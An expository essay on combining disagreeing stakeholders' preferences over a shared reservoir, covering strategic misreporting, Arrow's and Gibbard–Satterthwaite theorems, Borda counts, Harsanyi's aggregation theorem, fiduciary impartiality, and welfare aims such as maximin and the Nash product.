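# Acting for stakeholders who disagree about a shared resource: how to combine their preferences, and what social choice theory rules out

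## One decision-maker, several stakeholders and one resource

A shared resource often has a single manager. A dam operator decides when to release water from the reservoir, and a trustee decides when to sell the assets that back a bond. The people who depend on the resource want different things from it, and the manager has a duty to all of them. The manager must find out what they want, turn their answers into one decision and carry it out. In economics, social choice theory studies ways to combine many people's preferences into a collective choice, and mechanism design studies how to set up the procedure when people may misreport their preferences to get their way. The problem also arises in trust law, when a trustee's beneficiaries disagree.

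The *agent* is the single decision-maker that controls the resource. A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose preferences the agent should serve, and a *plan* is a course of action open to the agent. A stakeholder's *report* is what it tells the agent about its own preferences, true or not. A *profile* consists of one preference or report for each stakeholder.

### How this differs from the tragedy of the commons

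In the best-known problem about shared resources, no one manages the resource. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the Oxford political economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so stunted and the ground so bare. He blamed self-interest, because a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) put rough numbers on the same reasoning. The extra animal is worth nearly +1 to its owner. The overgrazing has a value of about −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so the owner bears only a fraction. With ten herdsmen and an even split, he loses 0.1 and comes out about 0.9 ahead. Because every other herdsman has the same reason to add animals, the pasture fails.

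Hardin's solution to overuse was to end free access. He considered selling America's National Parks, or keeping them public and allocating the right to enter by auction, merit, lottery or queue. Once somebody allocates that right and can enforce the allocation, overuse stops being the main worry. The users still want different things, but they can now influence the outcome only through what they tell the allocator, so their strategic behaviour shifts from how they use the resource to what they report.

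### The reservoir

In this example, a reservoir has one operator and three stakeholders: a city that gets its drinking water from it, farms that irrigate from it and a fishery downstream. For the coming season, the operator can hold the water back, release it steadily, or release it in a flood pulse, a short high flow that helps fish spawn. The City wants the reservoir kept full in case of drought. The Farms need water throughout the growing season. The Fishery wants the pulse, but would rather have the water held back than released steadily. Each stakeholder's utility, a number for how much it values a plan, runs from 0 for its worst plan to 10 for its best.

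| | Hold | Steady release | Flood pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Farms | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fishery | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 15 |

The operator needs a way to turn three reports into one plan. A *decision rule* is a function that maps every possible profile to one plan, and a *ranking rule* is a function that maps a profile of rankings to one ranking of all the plans. These are known in the literature as a "social choice function" and a "social welfare function". The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the standard notation, in which N = {1, …, n} is the set of stakeholders, A is the set of plans and ≻ᵢ is stakeholder i's order of preference over A. A decision rule f maps each profile (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) to a single member of A, and a ranking rule maps it to a complete order ≻* of A. A ranking is useful when the first choice may be blocked, by a jammed gate for example,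 because it identifies the runner-up.

Rules also differ in how much information they require. If the operator asks only for each stakeholder's favourite plan, every plan here gets one vote, which gives the operator no basis for choosing. Adding up utilities breaks the tie, but it requires numbers from the stakeholders and assumes that a point for the City counts the same as a point for the Farms.

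### What to aim at, and how to get honest reports

Even if the operator knew the whole table, it would still have to decide what to aim for. Choosing the highest total selects the steady release, at 16, and leaves the Fishery with nothing. Somebody might reasonably object to that, and no further fact about the water would settle the argument. The choice of aim is a matter of values, and the operator would face it even if every stakeholder were truthful. Arrow's theorem constrains that choice in the case of ranking rules.

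Stakeholders may also have a reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose the operator announces that it will ask each stakeholder to score every plan from 0 to 10, add up the scores and carry out the plan with the highest total. If everyone answers honestly, the steady release wins and the Fishery gets 0. The Fishery cannot get the flood pulse by lying, because it already gives that plan the maximum and the steady release the minimum. But it can report 10 instead of 4 for holding the water back. The reported totals are then 20 for holding, 16 for the steady release and 15 for the flood pulse, so the operator holds the water back and the Fishery gets a plan worth 4 to it. Any score above 6 for holding would have been enough.

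The City gains 4 from this without having lied, and the Farms lose 10. The true total drops from 16 to 14. As with Hardin's herdsman, the one who acts gains and someone else bears the loss. The operator can't detect the lie from the reports alone, because a fishery that really valued a full reservoir at 10 would report the same numbers.

In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) first fixes a goal and then asks whether any procedure can achieve it. In his example, an energy authority must choose gas, oil, coal or nuclear power for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 of the world, both consumers care mostly about the present, and in state 2 they give great weight to the future. The authority wants a source that each of them ranks first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

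Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob which state they are in. If both say "state 1", it picks oil. If both say "state 2", it picks gas. If they disagree, it flips a coin. Alice prefers gas in either state, so she always says "state 2", and Bob prefers oil in either state, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore flips the coin every time and picks the right source half the time.

Maskin then replaces the question with a small game. Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right, and the two moves together determine the source:

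| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so he goes Left whatever Alice does. Alice can predict this and picks Top because she prefers oil to nuclear, so the result is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, Bob responds with Right, and the result is gas. The authority can therefore achieve its aim this way, even though asking directly failed.

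The game assumes that Alice and Bob both know the state, and therefore each other's rankings, which may not be true of a reservoir's stakeholders. In state 1, Alice chooses Top because she can predict Bob's move. Farms that didn't know what the fishery wants couldn't make such a prediction. This is one reason to look for rules under which stakeholders do best by being honest, without having to guess anything about the others.

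### Terms for judging a rule

A decision rule f is *strategyproof* if no stakeholder can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every stakeholder i with true preference ≻ᵢ, every false report ≻ᵢ′ and every set of reports ≻₋ᵢ from the others, i likes f(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) at least as much as f(≻ᵢ′, ≻₋ᵢ). A rule fails this standard if misreporting helps a stakeholder in even one profile, as it does under the highest-total rule in the reservoir table.

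Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. An operator that holds the water whatever anyone reports gives nobody a reason to lie. But its rule violates *unanimity*, the requirement that the rule follow the stakeholders when they all prefer the same plan, because it would hold the water even if the City, the Farms and the Fishery all wanted a flood pulse. An operator that always carries out the City's favourite plan satisfies both unanimity and strategyproofness, but its rule is *dictatorial*, meaning that one fixed stakeholder's preference settles the outcome in every profile. (The Farms get their favourite under the highest-total rule with honest reports, but they aren't dictators, because the rule selects plans other than their favourite in other profiles.) By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if stakeholders may rank the plans in any order, a strategyproof rule that can select any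 of three or more plans must be dictatorial.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. All three reservoir plans are Pareto-efficient, since each is some stakeholder's favourite and any other plan would be worse for that stakeholder. A steady release through a leaking canal, worth 6 to the City, 8 to the Farms and 0 to the Fishery, would not be, because the ordinary steady release is better for the Farms and no worse for the others. Pareto efficiency rules out wasteful plans like this one but does not settle which of the three to choose.

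### One level for everybody, or a share for each

Whichever plan the operator picks applies to all three stakeholders, just as a dam has one height and a public park has one set of rules for everyone. Other resources can be divided, and the agent then decides how much each user gets, such as how many acre-feet of water.

The distinction affects what stakeholders are likely to care about. When the resource is divided into shares, a stakeholder may care only about its own. *Aggregation* calls such preferences private, and calls preferences "nosy" when people also care about what others receive. If the agent can be confident that preferences are private, it has fewer possible preferences to provide for, so more rules may be strategyproof. The temptation to misreport also differs. A user who wants a bigger share will tend to overstate its need. The Fishery, facing a single level for all, exaggerated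 its support for a tolerable second choice to block the plan it liked least.

Managing a real river can involve both dividing its flow and maintaining a water level. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nevada v. United States et al* (1983) concerned the Truckee River, where the federal government had acted in court for both an irrigation project and the Pyramid Lake Indian Reservation, which had a famous fishery. A 1944 decree gave each of them rights to a share of the flow, but the fish needed the lake and lower river to stay high enough for them to reach their spawning grounds. Between 1920 and 1940, the lake lost about 20,000 acres of surface, a delta formed at the river's mouth and cut the fish off from those grounds, and two native species nearly died out.

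### What to settle before choosing a rule

The decision-maker has to settle several facts before comparing rules, including who counts as a stakeholder. Under the highest-total rule, leaving the City out of the reservoir table changes the winner to the flood pulse, with 15 against 10 and 4. Leaving out the Farms instead makes hold the winner, with 14 against 10 and 6. Whoever draws up the list of stakeholders may therefore decide the outcome before anyone reports their preferences. The choice to count the Farms as one stakeholder or as twenty may also decide it.

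The choice also depends on which plans are on the list. An engineer could perhaps design a steady release with a short pulse in spring, worth 5 to the City, 8 to the Farms and 6 to the Fishery. Its total of 19 would be higher than that of any of the three existing plans, but a rule can choose it only if someone proposes it.

Money lets winners compensate losers. If a point of utility were worth the same sum to everyone, the Farms could pay the City and the Fishery the value of 4 points each to accept the steady release instead of hold, and still be 2 points better off. Some agents can't use payments. A public official may have no authority to sell a flood pulse, and a poor stakeholder may have nothing to pay with.

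The agent also needs to know whether the decision will recur. A trust can sell its only asset just once, but a reservoir has a new season every year. The Fishery can therefore lose one year and win the next, and there is a record of its past reports.

The last question is whether the agent can commit to its rule. Suppose the operator promises to add up the reports but then suspects a trick and quietly lowers the Fishery's number for hold. Stakeholders who expect this will base their reports on the real procedure and ignore the announced one. Strategyproofness is a property of the rule the agent actually follows, so an agent that reserves the right to depart from its published formula cannot use that formula to claim strategyproofness.

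### Loyalty to principals who disagree

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, has a legal duty to act for the benefit of others, often called principals or beneficiaries. Most of the law concerns conflicts between a fiduciary's own interests and its principal's, but some of it deals with conflicts among principals, where the usual standard is a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman (2023) point out in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that an impartial fiduciary need not treat its beneficiaries equally. It may give them different weights as circumstances change, provided that neither self-interest nor favouritism affects the balance. An operator that chose the steady release could therefore be impartial and still leave the Fishery with nothing.

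Schwarcz (2010), in *Fiduciaries with Conflicting Obligations*, thinks that this guides actual decisions tolerably well in family trusts, where the person who set up the trust usually left some indication of what they wanted and preserving the assets is normally enough to satisfy everybody. It works badly for a trustee who acts for several classes of investors after a borrower has defaulted. That trustee has no founder's wishes to consult and has to increase the value of the assets, which means taking risks that suit some investors better than others. When Orion Finance, a large investment vehicle, defaulted, its senior investors, who were first in line for payment, wanted an immediate sale that would barely repay them. The subordinated investors, who would be paid after them, wanted to wait for prices to recover. An English court held that the trustee had to use its discretion on behalf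 of both classes, but did not say how.

Schwarcz proposes a way of using it. A senior investor can never receive more than the principal and accrued interest. If the assets already cover that sum, the trustee has done all it can for the senior class and should work for the subordinated one, for instance by delaying a sale when prices are likely to rise. He concedes that the delay could still hurt a senior investor who is short of cash. If the assets don't cover even the senior claims, he would have the trustee weigh the likelihood and size of each class's gains and losses. The first rule depends on the ceiling on senior claims. The City's claim on the reservoir has no such ceiling unless somebody sets one, say by fixing the amount of drinking water the City is entitled to and leaving the rest available to the others.

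Fear of lawsuits can also push a fiduciary toward the choice that seems easiest to defend. Schwarcz describes companies that managed pools of mortgages for investors after the 2008 crash. Cutting a struggling borrower's interest rate hurt the investors who owned the interest payments, and cutting the principal hurt those who owned the principal. The companies foreclosed instead. This may well have left investors as a whole with less, although Schwarcz cites research suggesting that some foreclosures made economic sense.

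Following a stakeholder's instructions doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict either. In one New York case that Schwarcz discusses, Mexico had bought over 95% of a railway company's defaulted bonds and wanted the railway's collateral for itself. The trustee, presumably at Mexico's direction, set a very low minimum price for an auction with no other bidders. The court held that the trustee owed loyalty to all the bondholders and that a disinterested party should have valued the collateral. Mexico was a legitimate stakeholder with a contractual right to give directions, but it used that right to serve its interest as a buyer.

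Public agents may fall outside this body of law. In 1973 the federal government went back to court for more Truckee River water, this time to preserve the Pyramid Lake fishery. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the 1944 decree bound the government, the tribe and the farmers, even though the government had represented both the reservation and the irrigation project in the original case. The Court reasoned that the law of private trustees does not apply where Congress has given the government both duties, and that the government does not compromise its obligation to one of these interests merely by also serving the other.

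Benthall and Shekman apply the private-law duties to software that acts for several people at once. They would have the designer identify the principals and assess each one's best interests before combining those interests, and they regard the choice of how to combine them as an ethical one. To limit misreporting, they suggest separating the assessment from the combining, so that the system stops learning people's interests from their behaviour once it starts acting on those interests. This removes some opportunities for manipulation, but it does little about a stakeholder like the Fishery, which knows from the start how the operator will use its answers.

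## Choosing what the agent should aim at

Even if every stakeholder answers honestly, the reservoir's operator still has to turn the answers into a decision, and its options depend on how much information the answers contain. Rankings are a natural place to start because an outsider can test them. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that if someone claims to prefer x to y, an observer can offer them the choice and see which one they take. The only comparable way to test how strongly they prefer x is to see which gambles they accept.

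### Majorities that run in a circle

The utilities in the reservoir table imply these rankings, from best to worst:

- City: hold, steady release, flood pulse
- Farms: steady release, flood pulse, hold
- Fishery: flood pulse, hold, steady release

One obvious method is to compare the plans two at a time and follow the majority. The City and the Fishery prefer hold to the steady release. The City and the Farms prefer the steady release to the flood pulse. The Farms and the Fishery prefer the flood pulse to hold. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever plan the operator picks, two of the three stakeholders prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

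An operator that runs a series of pairwise votes will still reach a decision, but the order of the votes determines it, so whoever sets the order can choose the plan. If the first vote is between hold and the steady release, hold wins and then loses to the flood pulse. If the first vote is between the steady release and the flood pulse, the steady release wins and then loses to hold. If the first vote is between hold and the flood pulse, the flood pulse wins and then loses to the steady release.

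Majority cycles can be rare. If three stakeholders each rank three plans without ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. But the reservoir's profile is one of those 12, so the operator needs a rule that also works when there is a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a much more general result, which he had worked out as a graduate student. Instead of examining one voting method after another, he wrote down conditions that a good ranking rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the conditions are:

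- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces an answer for every possible profile of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Collective ordering*: the answer always ranks all the plans from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if every stakeholder strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each stakeholder orders x and y. If nobody's order of those two plans differs between two profiles, their collective order doesn't differ either.
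- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no stakeholder whose strict preference between two plans always becomes the collective preference, whichever two plans they are and whatever the others think.

By Arrow's theorem, no ranking rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three plans and a finite number of stakeholders. Majority voting, for example, meets every condition except collective ordering.

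Arrow worked with a fixed list of plans and a fixed group of stakeholders, but a real operator's list changes from month to month. For example, a jammed gate might rule out the flood pulse in May, and an engineer might propose a new canal in June. The theorem still applies because it covers each list of three or more plans separately. If no rule can meet Arrow's conditions for June's list, no rule can meet them every month. But a changing list affects what the conditions mean in practice.

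Unrestricted domain requires the operator's rule to handle any rankings of the plans on the list, but not every plan that somebody might invent. Three plans can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three stakeholders can produce 2,197 profiles. The condition makes sense when the operator must fix its rule before it knows what people want, as it often must with a plan that nobody has tried. Arrow accepted that the condition could be too strong. If people are dividing something up and each is known to care only about getting more, the rule doesn't need to cover someone who wants less.

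An ordering of the plans by the stakeholders' combined preferences guarantees the operator a next-best plan if a jammed gate rules out the best one, which a cycle does not. Arrow also defended requiring an ordering by arguing that the result should not depend on the path taken to it. An operator with forty plans might split them into batches, pick the best of each and choose among the winners. If the combined preferences contain a cycle, the way the operator splits the plans can change the outcome.

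Unanimity prevents the operator from keeping an old plan when every stakeholder prefers the new one. Non-dictatorship is a weak safeguard, since it allows a rule under which the City decides every pair of plans but one. It can also rule out a harmless arrangement when the set of profiles is restricted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-member committee that votes by majority, in which one member always copies a neighbour's preferences. He is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. This can't happen with an unrestricted domain, because it includes profiles in which he disagrees with everyone.

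Independence compares two profiles over the same list of plans, though it is easily misread as a condition about adding or removing plans. Arrow illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, but that example changes the list and leaves everyone's preferences the same. An operator whose list changes can proceed in two ways. It can rank every plan that might ever come up and strike out the unavailable ones each month, which never changes the order of the rest. But by Arrow's theorem, if such a ranking meets the other four conditions, opinions about unavailable plans will sometimes determine the order of the available ones. Alternatively, the operator can make a new ranking from each month's list. Opinions about missing plans then have no effect, but two plans may swap places when a third is added or removed.

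### Why no ranking rule escapes

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) proves the theorem by assuming that a rule meets every condition except non-dictatorship and then finding the dictator. Here the flood pulse, the hold and the steady release stand for any three plans.

Step 1 shows that if every stakeholder ranks a plan either first or last, the collective ranking must also put it first or last. Suppose each stakeholder ranks the flood pulse first or last, but the collective ranking puts it in between, with hold at least as high as the flood pulse and the flood pulse at least as high as the steady release. Now suppose every stakeholder moves the steady release above hold. Because the flood pulse is at one end of each ranking, they can do this without changing how they order it against either of the other plans. By independence, its collective order against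 each of them stays the same, so hold must still be at least as high as the steady release. But everyone now prefers the steady release to hold, so unanimity puts it strictly above hold. This is a contradiction, so the flood pulse cannot have been in between.

In Step 2, we show that one stakeholder can move a plan from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top. At first, everyone ranks the flood pulse last, so by unanimity it is last collectively. The City, the Farms and the Fishery then move it to first place in their own rankings, one after another. Once all three have done so, unanimity puts it first collectively. One of these moves must therefore be the first to raise it off the bottom, and by Step 1 it goes straight to the top. Suppose the Farms make that move. We call the profiles just before and just after it the "before" and "after" profiles.

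Step 3 shows that the Farms dictate the order of hold and the steady release. Suppose the Farms change their "after" ranking to put hold first, the flood pulse second and the steady release third. The City and the Fishery may order hold and the steady release however they like, but each keeps the flood pulse at the same end of its ranking. Everyone now orders hold and the flood pulse as in the "before" profile, where the flood pulse came last collectively, so hold is collectively above the flood pulse. Everyone orders the flood pulse and the steady release as in the "after" profile, where the flood pulse came first collectively, so the flood pulse is collectively above the steady release. Hold is therefore collectively above the steady release, whatever the City and the Fishery think of those two plans. By independence, this is true in every profile where the Farms prefer hold to the steady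 release. The same argument works with the two plans swapped.

Step 4 is to show that the Farms also dictate the remaining two pairs. Repeating the argument with the steady release in place of the flood pulse shows that some stakeholder dictates the order of hold and the flood pulse. That stakeholder must be the Farms, because their move from "before" to "after" reversed the collective order of this pair while the City and the Fishery changed nothing. With hold in that role instead, the same argument covers the last pair, the flood pulse and the steady release.

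A different rule might make the City or the Fishery the dictator, but every rule that meets the other four conditions has one.

### Counting positions

The proof relies heavily on independence, which one of the oldest voting methods, the *Borda count*, does not satisfy. It gives a plan one point for each plan that a stakeholder ranks below it. With three plans, a stakeholder's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0.

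In the reservoir profile, every plan scores 3. Now suppose the Fishery moves hold above the flood pulse, so that its ranking becomes hold, flood pulse, steady release. Hold rises to 4, the steady release stays at 3 and the flood pulse drops to 2. Hold now beats the steady release, although no stakeholder has changed how it ranks those two plans against each other.

Whether this counts against the method depends on why independence seemed attractive. Maskin thinks the best reason for it is that it prevents spoilers. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. If officials count only first choices, Trump wins with 40% because Rubio splits the opposition, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Kasich first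 and Trump second, Kasich would clearly have beaten Trump. They prefer Kasich to Trump either way, so a rule that satisfied independence would put Kasich ahead of Trump in both cases.

But independence also excludes evidence about how strongly people feel. If the Fishery ranks the flood pulse between hold and the steady release, that is some evidence that it sees a wide gap between hold and the steady release. For any three numbers, the highest and the lowest are further apart than either is from the middle one. Maskin shows that, for an observer with no prior information that distinguishes the plans, the expected gap between two plans is therefore larger when a third lies between them.

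Maskin proposes a weaker condition that lets the collective order of two plans depend both on how each stakeholder orders them and on how many plans each stakeholder puts between them. It still rules out spoilers of the kind in the primary example. The Borda count is the only ranking rule that satisfies this condition together with some milder requirements, such as treating all stakeholders alike and all plans alike. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, so it is of little direct use to an operator with three stakeholders. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by also requiring that small changes in preferences not have excessive effects.

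The assumption that the observer can't tell the plans apart matters a lot when somebody controls the list. Suppose an engineer adds a second flood pulse that starts a day later, and every stakeholder ranks it just below the original. With four plans, the scores run from 3 to 0. The original flood pulse now gets 6 points, the steady release 5, hold 4 and the late flood pulse 3. Adding the near-copy turns a three-way tie into a win for the original flood pulse, because it gives the original an extra point in every ranking. The operator can't infer the strength of anyone's preferences from the wider gaps in rank.

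### What numbers add

Rankings also leave out how well off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two transfers from Peter to Paul. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the second, Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so a rule based only on their rankings must judge the two transfers alike. Arrow's conditions allow an agent to consider facts other than preferences, such as income, but by his theorem those facts can matter only where the dictator is indifferent.

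*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes richer information about people's well-being as the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. Grades add a little of this information. Suppose the operator treats the scores in the reservoir table as grades and ranks the plans by their median grades. The steady release comes first with 6, ahead of the flood pulse with 5 and hold with 4. With an odd number of stakeholders, this method meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. It works only if the stakeholders understand the grades in the same way. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable" and nobody knows which standard each person uses, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

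In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that utilities do not remove the impossibility unless the agent can compare them between people. Suppose the operator thinks each stakeholder's numbers are meaningful but doesn't know how one stakeholder's scale relates to another's. The operator's ranking should then stay the same if only the unit and zero point of the City's scale change. By independence, the City can affect the order of hold and the steady release only through its numbers for those two options. But changing the unit and zero point can turn 10 and 6 into 100 and 1, so the operator must treat a mild preference like a strong one. It can use only the order of the two numbers, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

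Different aims need different comparisons. *Total welfare* adds up the stakeholders' utilities. *Maximin* chooses the plan whose worst-off stakeholder does best. Leximin extends maximin by breaking ties with the second-worst-off stakeholder, then the third, and so on. The *Nash product*, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, multiplies the stakeholders' gains over a fallback, which is what each would have without an agreement. The agent maximizes (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where uᵢ is stakeholder i's utility from the plan and dᵢ is its utility from the fallback.

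The original reservoir scores cannot separate these aims properly. They give each stakeholder's worst plan 0 by definition, and every plan is somebody's worst, so the lowest utility and the product are 0 for all three plans. The operator needs to know how the stakeholders stand relative to one another. Suppose it finds that leaving the dam unmanaged would be equally bad for all of them and uses this as the common zero and the fallback. Suppose also that on this scale the City's worst plan is worth 3, the Farms' worst plan 4 and the Fishery's worst plan 1. Adding these amounts to the original scores gives:

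| | Hold | Steady release | Flood pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Farms | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Fishery | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Lowest | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 260 | 126 | 297 |

Total welfare selects the steady release, maximin selects hold and the Nash product selects the flood pulse.

Errors in the utilities affect the aims differently. If the operator has underestimated the City's utility by 5 points under every plan, correcting the error raises every total by 5, and the steady release still has the highest. Comparing totals requires knowing only how much each stakeholder gains or loses between plans, so the operator doesn't need to know who is better off than whom. Maximin does require this. After the correction, the lowest utility under the flood pulse is 8, and the flood pulse replaces hold as the maximin choice.

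If the City's numbers were in the wrong unit and should all be twice as large, the totals would become 35, 33 and 26, and hold would win. Adding up welfare therefore requires a common unit. Ranking options by the Nash product works without one, because doubling the City's numbers doubles every option's product, so the flood pulse still ranks first.

Maximin doesn't require measuring how much better off one stakeholder is than another. If the operator replaces every number in the table with its square root, all nine positions stay in the same order, so maximin still selects hold. But the totals become about 7.8, 7.7 and 8.0, so total welfare selects the flood pulse.

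Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if an agent can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, ranking plans by total welfare is the only method that treats everyone alike and meets counterparts of Arrow's conditions, with a somewhat stronger form of unanimity. The Nash product avoids comparisons between people by using the fallback as a reference point, but the order of two plans then depends on how each stakeholder values the fallback. If the fallback counts as a plan, this dependence violates independence.

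Scoring every plan from 0 to 10 still makes such a comparison, because it assumes that the difference between the best and worst plan matters equally to everyone. The scores also depend on which plans are on the list. Suppose the operator adds the option of draining the reservoir for repairs, which the City considers as far below the flood pulse as the flood pulse is below hold. The City's scores become 10 for hold, 8 for the steady release, 5 for the flood pulse and 0 for draining. If draining is no worse for the Farms and the Fishery than the plans they already score at 0, their scores don't change. The totals are then 14 for hold, 18 for the steady release and 20 for the flood pulse. The flood pulse has overtaken the steady release because the operator added an option that nobody needs to take seriously. An operator whose list changes every month should tie its scales to fixed reference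 points instead of that month's best and worst plans.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding up utilities by considering choices under risk. A lottery here assigns a probability to each plan. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, we can assign each plan a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the City's scores are utilities of this kind, its score of 6 for the steady release means that it is indifferent between the steady release and a lottery with a 60% chance of hold and a 40% chance of the flood pulse, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

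Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the assumptions of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem for a fixed population:

1. Each stakeholder's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The agent's overall ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If every stakeholder finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If, in addition, some stakeholder strictly prefers A, the agent ranks A strictly higher.

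The agent therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, where Uᵢ is stakeholder i's expected utility and every weight wᵢ is positive. Roughly, the reasoning is that if two lotteries give every stakeholder the same expected utility, assumption 3 applies in both directions and the agent must rank them equally. The agent's valuation of a lottery can therefore depend only on the expected utilities U₁ to Uₙ. When lotteries are mixed, each stakeholder's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of their expected utilities from the original lotteries, and by assumption 2 the agent's valuation averages in the same way. A function of U₁ to Uₙ that preserves such averages is a weighted sum plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The strict part of assumption 3 allows the agent to choose positive weights.

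Mongin (1994) reports that Harsanyi believed the theorem relied only on Pareto optimality and Bayesian postulates of rationality. The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be, and the weights can decide which plan wins. With the original reservoir scores and equal weights, the steady release wins with 16. If the Farms' weight is 0.8, all three plans score 14. At 0.7, hold wins with 14, compared with 13.5 for the flood pulse and 13 for the steady release. To justify equal weights, the operator needs a separate argument for why a point for the City matters as much as a point for the Farms.

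Critics have also questioned the assumptions. Suppose one coin toss gives the City and the Fishery 10 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another gives one of them 10 and the other 0, depending on how the coin lands. Each stakeholder expects 5 from either toss, so assumption 3 implies that the tosses are equally good. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first, which always gives both stakeholders the same amount. Greaves also mentions the objection that an agent should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, which matters when stakeholders disagree about the chance of a drought.

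Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but disputed its connection with welfare. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose among lotteries, and those choices may reflect their attitude to risk as well as how much each plan benefits them. An independent measure might put the City's welfare at 10 for hold, 3.6 for the steady release and 0 for the flood pulse. A cautious City might still refuse to swap the steady release for a gamble between hold and the flood pulse unless the chance of hold was at least 60%, which would make its utility for the steady release 6. If the utilities of the Farms and the Fishery match their welfare, total utility is highest for the steady release, at 16, but total welfare is highest for the flood pulse, at 15, compared with 14 for hold and 13.6 for the steady release.

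Greaves replies that there may be no independent 3.6 to discover. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make them precise using choices under risk. In her view, the Sen–Weymark objection is largely about the meaning of a word. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that one defence of Harsanyi's interpretation identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it settles the normative question. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead add assumptions that would give the theorem's conclusion a utilitarian meaning.

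Even if Greaves is right about the word, the operator must decide whether to count the City's caution, because the winning plan depends on it. Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk are morally relevant when the options involve no uncertainty, as in an election between known candidates. Such attitudes are harder to dismiss at a reservoir, where the City wants water held back mainly because of the risk of drought.

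### What speaks for each aim

Total welfare counts how much everyone gains or loses. Harsanyi offered a second argument for it, based on an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. If that observer follows expected utility theory, they will rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities. This aim suits an operator that can measure benefits in a common unit and accept large differences in how people fare. Maximizing total welfare leaves the Fishery with 1 point and the Farms with 14 in the table with a common zero.

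John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose the arrangement under which the worst-off do best. Greaves attributes the difference to the theory of choice, since Rawls replaced expected utility with maximin, which she calls highly non-standard. An operator may have good reason to protect the worst-off without accepting Rawls's argument, for instance if running short of drinking water is far worse than losing part of a harvest. But maximin gives no weight to how much better-off stakeholders lose. In the same table, it would still select hold if the steady release gave the Fishery 3.9 points instead of 1. The Farms would then lose 10 points to raise the lowest score from 3.9 to 4.

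The Nash product falls between these two aims. Doubling one stakeholder's gain while halving another's leaves the product unchanged, so a point counts for more when it goes to someone who has gained little. The operator also doesn't have to decide how many of the City's points equal one of the Farms'. Its weakness is that the choice depends on the fallback. Suppose an unmanaged dam would leave the Fishery 3 points worse off than the operator thought, so that the Fishery's gain from each plan is 3 points larger. The products become 416 for hold, 504 for the steady release and 378 for the flood pulse. The steady release now has the highest product, so the worse fallback has moved the choice from the Fishery's favourite plan to its least favourite. This is expected in bargaining, where a party with poor alternatives has little leverage, but it is an odd way for an agent to treat someone it has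 a duty to serve.

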